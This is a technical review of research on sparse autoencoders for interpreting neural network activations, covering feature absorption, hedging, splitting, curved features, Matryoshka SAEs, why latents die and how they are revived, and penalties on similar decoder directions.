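To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main first-letter latents. They estimated how much each active latent contributed to the model's spelling of the token. They counted a token as a case of absorption if one latent's effect was at least 1.0 larger than any other's and its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly.

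"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE it tested on a language model, including hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and some trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates. The metric probably misses many cases, because it ignores partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once. It also works only in the first 18 layers of Gemma 2 2B, because after that the model has moved the spelling information to another token's position.

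However, all of this evidence concerns the first letters of tokens. The token "short" always starts with "S", and few pairs of concepts are related so exactly. The toy experiments suggest that absorption will be weaker when the relationship is looser. Absorption still matters for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect something, such as deceptive behaviour.

### Hedging

Absorption gets worse in wider SAEs, but narrow SAEs have a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, it mixes part of one into the latent for the other.

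The simplest case is an SAE with a single latent and the same two features as before, with $p_{10}=0.20$ and $p_{11}=0.05$. Ideally the latent would represent $w_1$ and ignore $w_2$, which gives an average squared error of 0.05. But the best single direction for reconstruction is the leading eigenvector of $E[xx^{\top}]$, as in principal component analysis. In the coordinates $w_1$ and $w_2$, this matrix is

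$$E[xx^{\top}]=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.05\\0.05&0.05\end{pmatrix},$$

and its leading eigenvector is proportional to $w_1 + 0.24\,w_2$. Using that direction lowers the error to 0.038. The calculation ignores biases and sparsity, but it agrees well with the experiment. When Chanin and colleagues trained a single-latent SAE on features with these probabilities, the latent's cosine similarity with $w_2$ was about a quarter of its similarity with $w_1$.

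Hedging requires only that features be correlated, while absorption requires something close to a hierarchy. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent hedging between positively correlated features, because a mixed latent fires on more inputs. It doesn't help when the features never occur together or form a strict hierarchy, because mixing then doesn't make the latent fire more often.

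Hedging also affects the weights differently from absorption. Absorption gives the general latent's encoder a negative component of the specific feature but leaves that feature out of its decoder direction. Hedging mixes other features into the encoder and decoder in the same way. Chanin and colleagues used this difference to detect hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training it alongside an unchanged version, and compared the decoder directions of the original latents in the two SAEs. If those latents had been hedging, the new latents should take over the features mixed into them, so the old directions should shift along the new ones.

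The shift was larger than chance at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much larger at 4,096 and below. One new latent detected links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost most of the new latent's direction detected "rel", an HTML attribute that introduces such links. The two fit the pattern of a specific feature mixed into a more general one.

### New features or finer versions of old ones?

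In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask used the stitching method described earlier to test whether wider SAEs learn new content or only split what narrower ones had already found. They compared two SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. Of the larger SAE's latents, 657 (43%) had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every latent in the smaller one. The table shows how adding each latent on its own changed the smaller SAE's reconstruction error.

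| Highest cosine with the smaller SAE | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.7 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Most of the dissimilar latents therefore carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. One of them responds to "make sure", while its closest match in the smaller SAE (cosine similarity 0.35) responds to words such as "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 at once lowered the error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent SAE had an error 18% lower.

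Some of the similar latents were almost exact counterparts, such as a pair that both responded to "with" and had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Others were parts of a split. For example, the 768-latent SAE had one latent for days of the week, while an SAE with 49,152 latents had separate latents for individual days. The general latent's direction was close to the average of the separate latents' directions.

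Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and judged by the change in error, it misclassifies about a fifth of the latents. Some of the 281 exceptions may have lowered the error only because an L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate its activations, and a second latent with a similar direction can make up the shortfall.

They also combined dissimilar latents from several SAEs into one SAE and retrained its decoder. With 40,214 latents, the combined SAE had a lower reconstruction error than an ordinary one with 98,304. But the combined SAEs used many more latents per input, so this doesn't show that more than half of the ordinary SAE's latents were unnecessary. A combined SAE with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size. An ordinary SAE seems to use much of its extra width to describe the same content with fewer active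 latents.

Leask and colleagues then asked whether the latents of a wide SAE are combinations of simpler ones. They trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and reconstructed each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE from about four of them. Besides the parts mentioned earlier, the Einstein latent's meta-latents included ones for astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". We would expect the last of these if the Einstein latent had absorbed a first-letter feature.

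The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. Leask and colleagues also checked whether the decompositions made sense by giving a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to pick the right latent from five. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the wide SAE's latents are far from pure combinations of meta-latents. The Einstein latent may combine "scientist" and "famous person" with something specific to Einstein that later layers use. Decomposing the directions cannot show whether the network treats Einstein as a unit. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the width to suit the task.

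### Curved features

Splitting has no obvious end when the underlying feature is continuous. Take activations that lie on a circle of radius 1, and suppose $n$ latents point in evenly spaced directions around it. If only the closest latent fires on each point, with the best possible strength, the average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n},$$

which is about 0.050 for 8 latents and 0.006 for 24. More latents always help, but their directions crowd together. Neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71 when there are 8 of them and 0.97 when there are 24. A threshold of 0.9 would label all 24 as near copies, although each covers a different part of the circle.

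*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, models SAE training as dividing $N$ latents among features. A *feature manifold* is a feature whose values form a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape. If feature $i$ appears with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the total loss is $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$, where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss from feature $i$ when it appears. For a feature that is either on or off, the first latent removes all the avoidable loss, and a second doesn't reduce it further. If all features were like this, the SAE would learn the $N$ most common ones.

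For a manifold, the loss may instead fall gradually, as $n^{-\beta}$. At the best allocation, one more latent is worth the same wherever it goes, which means that $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is equal for all features and

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} .$$

A feature that is a thousand times more common than another receives about 32 times as many latents when $\beta = 1$ and about 720 times as many when $\beta = 0.05$.

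The number of features that receive a latent depends on how quickly features become rare. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, this number grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, ten times as many latents represent only five times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on or off, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

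It is unclear whether real SAEs behave like this. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points spread over the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. The SAE had apparently learned one latent for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distance more realistic, because features in real networks fire with different intensities, and regard this result as the best argument that manifolds are harmless.

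The value of $\alpha$ is even less certain. Michaud and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on the firing frequencies of latents in two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. But those frequencies fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and the model's slope is $-(1+\alpha)$. Taken at face value, the slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, and the problem would disappear. Michaud and colleagues also warn that absorption and splitting distort the frequencies, so these figures are weak evidence either way.

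Decoder directions offer a more direct check, since heavy tiling of a manifold should produce many latents with very close neighbours. The Gemma SAEs had few such latents. In some of them, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined further, all of those neighbours were dead. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty on the image network Inception-v1 had a larger share of latents with close neighbours. These might be tiles or copies, as L1 does little to discourage copies. Comparing the inputs on which the neighbours fire would help to tell them apart, because copies fire on the same inputs while tiles mostly fire on different ones.

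### Matryoshka SAEs

The main attempt to address these problems through the structure of the SAE is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025 and named after Russian nesting dolls. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. With $\hat{x}_m$ as the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ as their sparsity penalty, the loss is

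$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \Big(\|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda S_m\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of group sizes. The smallest group has to capture as much as possible with few latents, which favours general features. Later latents can add detail without replacing them.

The "short" example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner group contains only the general latent for "starts with S", and the full dictionary also has the latent for "short". If the general latent fires on "short", the inner reconstruction lacks only $w_2$ and has a squared error of 1. If it does not fire, the inner reconstruction lacks both directions and the error is 2. With $p_{11}=0.05$, not firing adds 0.05 to the average error but reduces the sparsity penalty by $0.05\lambda$ at each of the two levels. Absorption therefore lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5.

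In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues object that each inner group of a Matryoshka SAE is itself a narrow SAE. In the same example, the inner group has a single latent, whose best direction is a mixture of $w_1$ and $w_2$. Matryoshka SAEs thus reduce absorption but increase hedging.

Chanin and colleagues propose balancing absorption against hedging by multiplying the loss of each inner group by an adjustable weight. Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder and hedging adds it, so the right balance might cancel the two. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave an almost perfect result, while a weight of zero produced absorption and a very large weight produced hedging.

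Chanin and colleagues then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using nested groups of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. The largest group had a weight of 1, and each smaller group's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger group's. A multiple of about 0.75 did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on measures of feature splitting, on classification from a few latents, and on a test of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept. It also kept absorption low. Higher multiples did better on a related test, which removes a misleading cue from a classifier, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They show that one weight cannot always balance every pair of features, since the right value depends on how often the features occur together.

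Nesting does not remove the incentive to split either. The outermost group still has the ordinary SAE loss, so its latents can keep splitting as the dictionary grows. The small groups limit splitting only because they have few latents, and the researcher chooses how many. The loss also does not compare latents within a group, so under an L1 penalty, copies in the same group still do not increase the loss.

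## Why do sparse autoencoder latents die, and what brings them back?

An SAE can divide one concept among dozens of latents while thousands of others never fire. Once a latent falls silent it tends to stay silent, because it stops learning. Let $w_j$ be the encoder weights of latent $j$, $c_j$ its own bias, and $b$ a bias that the SAE subtracts from every input and adds back after decoding. The latent's *pre-activation*, the value that enters the ReLU, is $z_j = w_j\cdot(x-b)+c_j$. On one example, the gradients of the squared error are

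$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_j} = -2f_j\,(x-\hat x), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = -2\,\mathbf{1}[f_j>0]\;\big(d_j\cdot(x-\hat x)\big)\,(x-b).$$

Both are zero when $f_j$ is zero, and so is the gradient of an L1 penalty. A latent that is zero on every example therefore gets no gradient, however much error it could remove. Rumelhart and Zipser's units had the same problem, because only winning units learned.

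A latent in a TopK SAE can be dead in either of two ways. It is *dead by ReLU* if its pre-activation is never positive, and *dead by TopK* if its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest. Suppose $k$ is 2 and four latents have pre-activations of 5, 3, 1 and −2 on one input. The latent at 1 would fire if either of the two larger pre-activations fell below 1, but the latent at −2 would stay at zero even if the other three latents were removed.

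### A large mean can silence latents before training

The share of latents that die can differ widely between networks, even with the same training recipe. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. The SAEs had the same architecture, settings and auxiliary losses. Death rates also varied between layers of the same network, ranging on the protein model ESM3 from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

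Simon and colleagues traced the difference to dimensions of the activation vector that are large and almost constant. Suppose one dimension is always near 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with an encoder weight of 0.01 on the large dimension gets about +10 from it on every input, and a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10. The other dimensions are too small to change the sign of either latent's total input, so the first latent always fires and the second never does.

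More generally, while the biases are still zero, the pre-activation splits into a constant part and a varying part:

$$z_j = w_j\cdot\mu + w_j\cdot(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation vector. With $\sigma$ as the vector of standard deviations for each dimension, the ratio $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$ measures how far the constant part dominates.

This ratio is enough to predict how many latents start out dead. With random encoder weights of length one in $D$ dimensions, the constant parts of different latents have a standard deviation of about $\|\mu\|/\sqrt D$. Across inputs, the varying part of a typical latent has a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt D$. If it is Gaussian, its largest value over 100,000 inputs is about 4.26 standard deviations. A latent is dead by ReLU if its constant part is too negative for even that swing to lift it above zero, which happens with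 probability

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

More latents die in a TopK SAE, because a latent fires only when its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest. When $\gamma$ is large, the $k$ latents whose weights align best with the mean fire on nearly every input. With 8,192 latents and $k=64$, a latent must reach a threshold 2.42 standard deviations above the average constant part. The proportion that never does is about $\Phi(2.42-4.26/\gamma)$, including the latents that are dead by ReLU. At $\gamma=5$, the formulas give 20% dead by ReLU and 94% dead in total. At $\gamma=15$, they give 39% and 98%.

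$\gamma$ is about 15 for AlphaFold3 and below 1 for GPT-2. About 98% of AlphaFold3's latents were dead before training. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genome models, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with latent death caused by ReLU and 0.89 with latent death caused by TopK. The formula predicted too many dead latents in some layers of ESM3, where occasional extreme activations reached 8 standard deviations and made latents fire that would have stayed inactive under a Gaussian distribution.

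### Recovery waits for the bias

The SAE could remove the offset by learning $b=\mu$. Simon and colleagues followed this process on synthetic data where they could set $\gamma$ directly. At $\gamma=20$, latents that were dead because TopK had not selected them revived within about 200,000 training steps. The living latents had first learned to reconstruct the mean and then reduced their activations, so other latents needed smaller activations to enter the top $k$.

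Latents that were dead by ReLU recovered much more slowly than those dead by TopK, and some were still dead after two million steps. Their own weights get no gradient, so only the shared bias can raise their pre-activations. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, none of these latents revived, while the latents dead by TopK recovered almost as before.

The bias learns slowly because a change in a weight is multiplied by the input, while a change in the bias is not. On a dimension with a constant value of 1,000, changing a weight by 0.001 moves the pre-activation by 1, but the bias must change by the full 1,000 to remove the offset. Common optimisers change each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step at most, so at a learning rate of 0.001 a bias entry can move only about 100 in 100,000 steps. Living latents slow the bias further by reconstructing the mean, which removes most of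 the error that would have trained the bias. When the bias trained alone, it reached 99% of the mean within about 120,000 steps, but in normal training it had reached only 87% after a million.

Two networks with the same $\gamma$ can therefore start with the same share of dead latents but recover at different speeds. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both had a $\gamma$ near 15 and about 98% dead latents at the start, but AlphaFold3's mean vector was 160 times longer. After training, AlphaFold3 still had 98% dead latents, while ESM3 had 83%.

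The lowered threshold also kills some living latents. As latents that carried the mean reduce their activations, some drop below zero and become dead by ReLU. At $\gamma=20$, these new deaths offset about half of the recovery from death by TopK. At $\gamma=30$ and above, they offset nearly all of it, so the total number of dead latents hardly changed even though individual latents were dying and reviving.

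A simple remedy is to start the bias at the centre of the activations instead of at zero. This reduced the share of latents that were dead at initialisation from 83% to almost none on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. In a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of an ordinary SAE's latents were dead by the end of training, while the share in the centred SAE stayed near zero throughout.

The extra live latents were useful. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that detected them with an F1 above 0.7. An ordinary SAE with 8,192 latents matched 73 concepts, a centred SAE of the same size matched 127, and a centred SAE with only 2,048 latents matched 100.

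The choice of centre matters when a few tokens have extreme activations, because these can pull the ordinary mean away from typical inputs. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of latents were dead at initialisation without centring and 89% were dead when the activations were centred on the ordinary mean. Centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activations, left none dead. SAE recipes have included centring since Bricken and colleagues used it in 2023, though some later ones left it out.

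Centring failed on one network, the genome model Evo1, where 73% of latents were still dead at initialisation and about 58% after training. Four of its 4,096 principal components carry 99% of the variance, so latents aligned with those few directions are selected over the others on almost every input. Rescaling every principal component to equal variance prevented these deaths at initialisation, but it also changes the objective, because an error in a direction with almost no variance then counts as much as an error in a dominant one.

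### Resampling and auxiliary losses

Researchers were reviving dead latents directly long before anyone had traced these causes. Bricken and colleagues used *resampling*. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. For each one, they drew an input at random with probability proportional to the square of the SAE's loss on it, so poorly reconstructed inputs were drawn most often. They rescaled the input to length one and used it as the latent's new decoder direction. They set the latent's encoder weights to the same direction, at a fifth of the average length of the living latents' encoder weights, and reset its bias to zero.

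Resampling interrupts training with sudden changes. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, instead gave dead latents a continuous task. On each input, their auxiliary loss, AuxK, takes the error $e = x-\hat x$ that the living latents leave behind. It selects the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations and uses them to form a reconstruction $\hat e$ of that error. Training then minimises

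$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e-\hat e\|_2^2 ,$$

so dead latents learn from what is missing without changing the main reconstruction until they win a place in the top $k$.

Gao and colleagues also initialized each latent with matching encoder and decoder directions. If the two directions are random and unrelated, a latent detects one pattern but adds a different one to the reconstruction, and training may make it inactive before the directions align. With both techniques, only 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4, compared with up to 90% in large SAEs without such measures.

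AuxK is less effective on networks with a large mean. It applies a ReLU to the pre-activations, so a latent whose pre-activation is always negative still gets no gradient. AuxK did reduce dead latents from about 75% to 25% in the middle layer of ESM3, but Simon and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to prevention. In their synthetic tests, AuxK kept the pre-activations of latents that were dead by TopK from falling below zero as the TopK threshold fell. It didn't make the bias learn faster, and it helped little at $\gamma=30$ and above, where most latents dead by ReLU had been dead from the start.

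Another method, ghost gradients, sends an artificial gradient to inactive latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, reports a big improvement on one-layer language models but little difference in initial tests on larger ones. A bug had applied ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. Anthropic concluded that it did not have a good understanding of when or why the method helped.

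Current practice depends on the type of SAE. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained several types on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. For the SAEs with an L1 penalty, they used neither resampling nor an auxiliary loss. They raised the penalty gradually over the first third of training, and dead latents were not a problem.

Their BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK limit to a whole batch, used AuxK with $k_{\text{aux}}$ set to half the input dimension and a smaller weight when few latents were dead, but dead latents still increased at the lowest L0 they tested, 15. Matryoshka SAEs had more dead latents, partly because AuxK trained all of them on the small error left by the full SAE. The first group's own reconstruction leaves a much larger error, but its dead latents were trained on the small one too. Giving each group its own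 auxiliary loss reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them. Many of these latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive within the time window.

Matching Pursuit SAEs never had dead latents in these tests. At each step, they choose the latent whose decoder direction best matches the remaining error, and they have no separate encoder that could keep a useful direction from firing. Their reconstructions were the best of any type, but their latents matched the known directions poorly.

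### The sparsity penalty and feature starvation

An SAE can also start with every latent alive and lose many of them during training. When Simon and colleagues trained a centred ReLU SAE on an image generator with an L1 weight of 0.1, about 80% of its latents died.

On an input where latent $j$ fires, the gradient of the loss with respect to its activation is $\lambda - 2\,d_j\cdot(x-\hat x)$. Training therefore lowers the activation whenever the dot product of the latent's decoder direction $d_j$ with the remaining error $x-\hat x$ is less than $\lambda/2$. If the error has length 10 in 512 dimensions, its dot product with a random unit direction typically has a size of about $10/\sqrt{512}\approx 0.44$, so with $\lambda=1$ training pushes most latents towards zero before they have learned anything. Raising $\lambda$ gradually gives them time to find useful directions.

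Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that latents die because the best sparse code under an L1 penalty is itself unstable when decoder directions are similar. In their view, resampling and auxiliary losses treat a symptom of this instability.

When two active latents have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99, moving the input by 0.1 along the line from one direction to the other changes the activations that best reconstruct it by +0.71 and −0.71. If the directions were perpendicular, the changes would be only 0.07 in size. A slight change in the input can therefore switch one latent off and another on. An encoder with a single linear layer and a ReLU cannot reproduce such sharp changes, and Chaudhry and colleagues argue that some latents end up with negative pre-activations and no gradient to reactivate them.

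Their alternative adapts the *elastic net* from statistics, which combines L1 and L2 penalties:

$$\tfrac12\|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\sum_j a_j|f_j| + \lambda_2\sum_j f_j^2 .$$

The L2 term stabilizes the code by penalizing very uneven solutions. The weights $a_j$ adapt during training. Each weight is $\sqrt{\bar f_{\text{ref}}/\bar f_j}$, limited to between 0.01 and 10, where $\bar f_j$ is a running average of latent $j$'s activation and $\bar f_{\text{ref}}$ is the average over the most active 5% of latents. A latent with a hundredth of the reference activity has a weight of 10, and one with four times the reference activity has a weight of 0.5.

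Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the more even use of latents partly to heavier penalties on very active ones, but this formula penalises rarely active latents most. That should make them more likely to die, so training begins with equal weights. In their tests, adaptive weights without the L2 term often caused collapse. The L2 term therefore looks like the better explanation for why latents survive.

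On Pythia-70M, a small language model, the new SAE used its 4,096 latents much more evenly than TopK did but reconstructed less well. The rows below give averages over three random seeds.

| Approximate L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90.4% | 85.4% |

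At an L0 of 128, the Gini coefficient of latent use was 0.903 with TopK and 0.670 with the elastic net. The busiest tenth of the latents supplied 86% of the total activation under TopK and 48% under the elastic net. But at an L0 of 16, TopK had fewer dead latents and better reconstruction.

The trade-off was steeper on Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents. At an L0 of about 128, the elastic net reduced dead latents from 80% to 39%, but the variance explained fell from 66% to 47%. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that many latents stayed dead because training was too short for rare features to appear often enough. Their SAEs saw about 3,000 tokens per latent, compared with about 61,000 data points per latent for Bricken and colleagues' largest SAE.

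None of the SAEs in this comparison used a revival method, so TopK ran without its usual auxiliary loss. The evidence that instability kills latents may also have another explanation. In a synthetic test, Chaudhry and colleagues made the true directions similar by adding the same component to each. TopK then lost about 98% of its latents and the elastic net about 41%. But a shared component can also give the data a large mean. If all 16 active features had a strength of 1, $\gamma$ would be about 12, high enough for the mechanism that Simon and colleagues describe to kill most latents at initialisation. Repeating the test with centred data would separate the two explanations.

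### Where death meets duplication

The elastic net's L2 term also rewards copies, because splitting an activation between them lowers the sum of squares. On Pythia-70M at an L0 of about 32, the 90th percentile of similarity between decoder directions was 0.63 for the elastic net and 0.33 for TopK, but on Llama the elastic net had the lower values at every L0 tested. Copying doesn't require a shortage of latents, since the TopK SAEs on Llama had decoder directions with a cosine similarity of 1.000 while 80% or more of their latents were dead.

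Dying latents can also come to resemble one another, like the rare latents with matching encoder directions but unrelated decoder directions in the replication of Bricken and colleagues' work. Anthropic's explanation is that these latents put nearly all their encoder weight on a few language model neurons that are only weakly active across the dataset. Most other latents put similar weight on those neurons but also put weight on others.

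Anthropic hypothesizes that the rare latents never found a useful decoder direction, so each time one fired, training reduced its activation and shrank its weights on ordinary neurons. The weakly active neurons helped keep it from firing. If such a neuron is almost always at 0 and the SAE subtracts a bias of 0.1 from it, the encoder receives −0.1 on nearly every input. A weight of 5 on that neuron then lowers the pre-activation by 0.5, as a negative bias would. The same neurons can suppress all the failing latents in this way, which would explain why the latents' encoders match and why the shared direction reappears with new random seeds.

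These latents therefore stay off for nearly the same reason, but a redundancy measure based on the cosine similarity of decoder directions would count them as distinct. Separating their encoders would not help unless each latent also learned a decoder direction that reduced reconstruction error.

Resampling does not guarantee that a revived latent learns something new, because it points the latent's decoder direction along a whole input, not only the part that the SAE missed. Suppose an input contains a pattern that the SAE already represents, at strength 3, and a perpendicular pattern that it misses, at strength 2. The new decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the first pattern's latent, but only 0.55 with the missed pattern. Further training may turn it towards the missed pattern. But if many poorly reconstructed inputs contain the same missed pattern, several revived latents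 may turn towards it together.

AuxK is better targeted because it trains dead latents on the remaining error, which no longer contains the familiar pattern. But the selected latents reconstruct that error together, and the auxiliary loss does not penalise two of them for sharing a direction. The error may also consist mostly of small variations on common patterns, and then the revived latents would split existing concepts.

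No experiment described here settles the matter, because none follows latents through death and revival and compares them with latents that stayed alive. The concept counts from ESM3 are only indirect evidence. Enlarging a centred SAE from 2,048 to 8,192 latents raised the number of matched concepts from 100 to 127. The other new latents might represent concepts outside the list of 187, finer versions of those on it, or copies. These latents were also not revived ones, because centring had kept them from dying.

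### When silence may be useful

Reviving every latent makes sense only if the SAE needs them all. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added an L2 penalty on the weights of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The elastic net instead penalizes activations. The decoder directions had a fixed length of one, so the weight penalty could shrink only the encoder. A latent that never reaches the top $k$ gets no gradient from reconstruction, but the penalty keeps shrinking its encoder weights, which makes it even less likely to fire.

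With $k=40$, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive, or about 10%. Jedryszek and Crook counted a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.1. This criterion depends on the weights, not on how often the latent fires, and all 16,384 latents of the unpenalised SAE met it.

The surviving latents were much more reproducible across random seeds. Jedryszek and Crook counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same latent in an SAE trained from a different seed. The share of living latents that met this test rose from under 2% to about 35%. Their number also rose, from at most about 330 to roughly 600, so having fewer unstable latents in the total cannot explain the whole gain.

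The evidence on steering is weaker. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 living latents from each SAE, had a language model describe them, and added each described latent's direction to the network's activations as it generated text. A second model judged whether the text moved towards the described concept. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it. But these rates exclude latents without a valid description, and only 185 of the 300 from the penalised SAE received one, compared with all 300 from the other. If each missing description counted as a failure, the penalised SAE's rate would be 8.0%.

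At this setting, the penalty did not make the living latents more distinct: their mean absolute cosine was 0.042 with it and 0.043 without it. Jedryszek and Crook therefore attribute the better steering to the removal of weak or redundant latents. They suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn much the same features, but they did not train one. If they are right, most of the 16,384 latents were unnecessary for these purposes. The same pruning could hurt a search for rare features by removing the latents that represent them.

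## Do diversity and coverage terms improve sparse autoencoders?

Reviving or pruning latents changes how many an SAE uses, but those it uses can still overlap. Since 2024, some researchers have added terms to the training objective that target this overlap or how often each latent fires, while others have changed the training procedure.

### Penalties on similar directions

The simplest version, which Till proposed in 2024, adds the absolute cosine similarity of every pair of learned directions to the SAE's loss. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) summarises the reasoning for this penalty: a dense vector can be written as a sum of directions in infinitely many ways, so an SAE whose directions are far from perpendicular may miss the true features. For example, sparsity rewards a latent for "blue square", which overlaps with the latents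 for "blue" and "square". The proposal assumes that the network's own features are nearly perpendicular. If they are not, the penalty should noticeably worsen the reconstruction.

The penalty has to act on the decoder, because latents can overlap without having similar encoder weights. Let "blue" be the direction $(1,0)$ and "square" be $(0,1)$. Suppose one latent fires on blue things that are not square, another on blue squares, and a third on squares that are not blue. Encoder weights of $(1,-1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ produce this behavior, with a bias of −1 on the second latent. No two of these weight vectors have a positive cosine similarity, so comparing encoders would reveal no overlap. The decoder directions are $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, and the second has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each of the others.

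In the discussion that followed Till's proposal, one researcher tried a penalty on an SAE with 8,192 latents and 512 input dimensions, trained on a one-layer language model. The reconstruction score fell slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, and L0 rose slightly, from about 17 to about 18. The cosines had one peak near 0.3 and another near 0.05, which is close to the Welch bound of 0.043 for a dictionary of this size. The test did not show whether the latents had become more meaningful.

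*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the sum of squared inner products over all pairs of decoder directions in a TopK SAE. As the Welch bound shows, such a sum can be as low for a dictionary of copies as for a well-spread one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, avoid this by penalising only each latent's closest neighbour. To save time, they shuffle the latents into $K$ chunks at each step and look for neighbours within each chunk $C_k$:

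$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i\in C_k}\Big(\max_{j\in C_k,\ j\neq i}\cos(d_i,d_j)\Big)^2 .$$

With eight chunks, two copies land in the same chunk on about one step in eight. Training lasted about 244,000 steps, so any pair would share a chunk about 30,000 times.

Korznikov and colleagues added this term, with a weight of 0.25, to a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 70, the average cosine to the closest neighbour fell by a factor of 2.7, to nearly the level of random directions. The absorption rate fell by 65%. They also trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions, as Leask and colleagues had done, and it explained 15% less of their variance. Results on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and of Llama 3 8B were similar:

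| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Closest cosine | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 |
| Gemma, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 |
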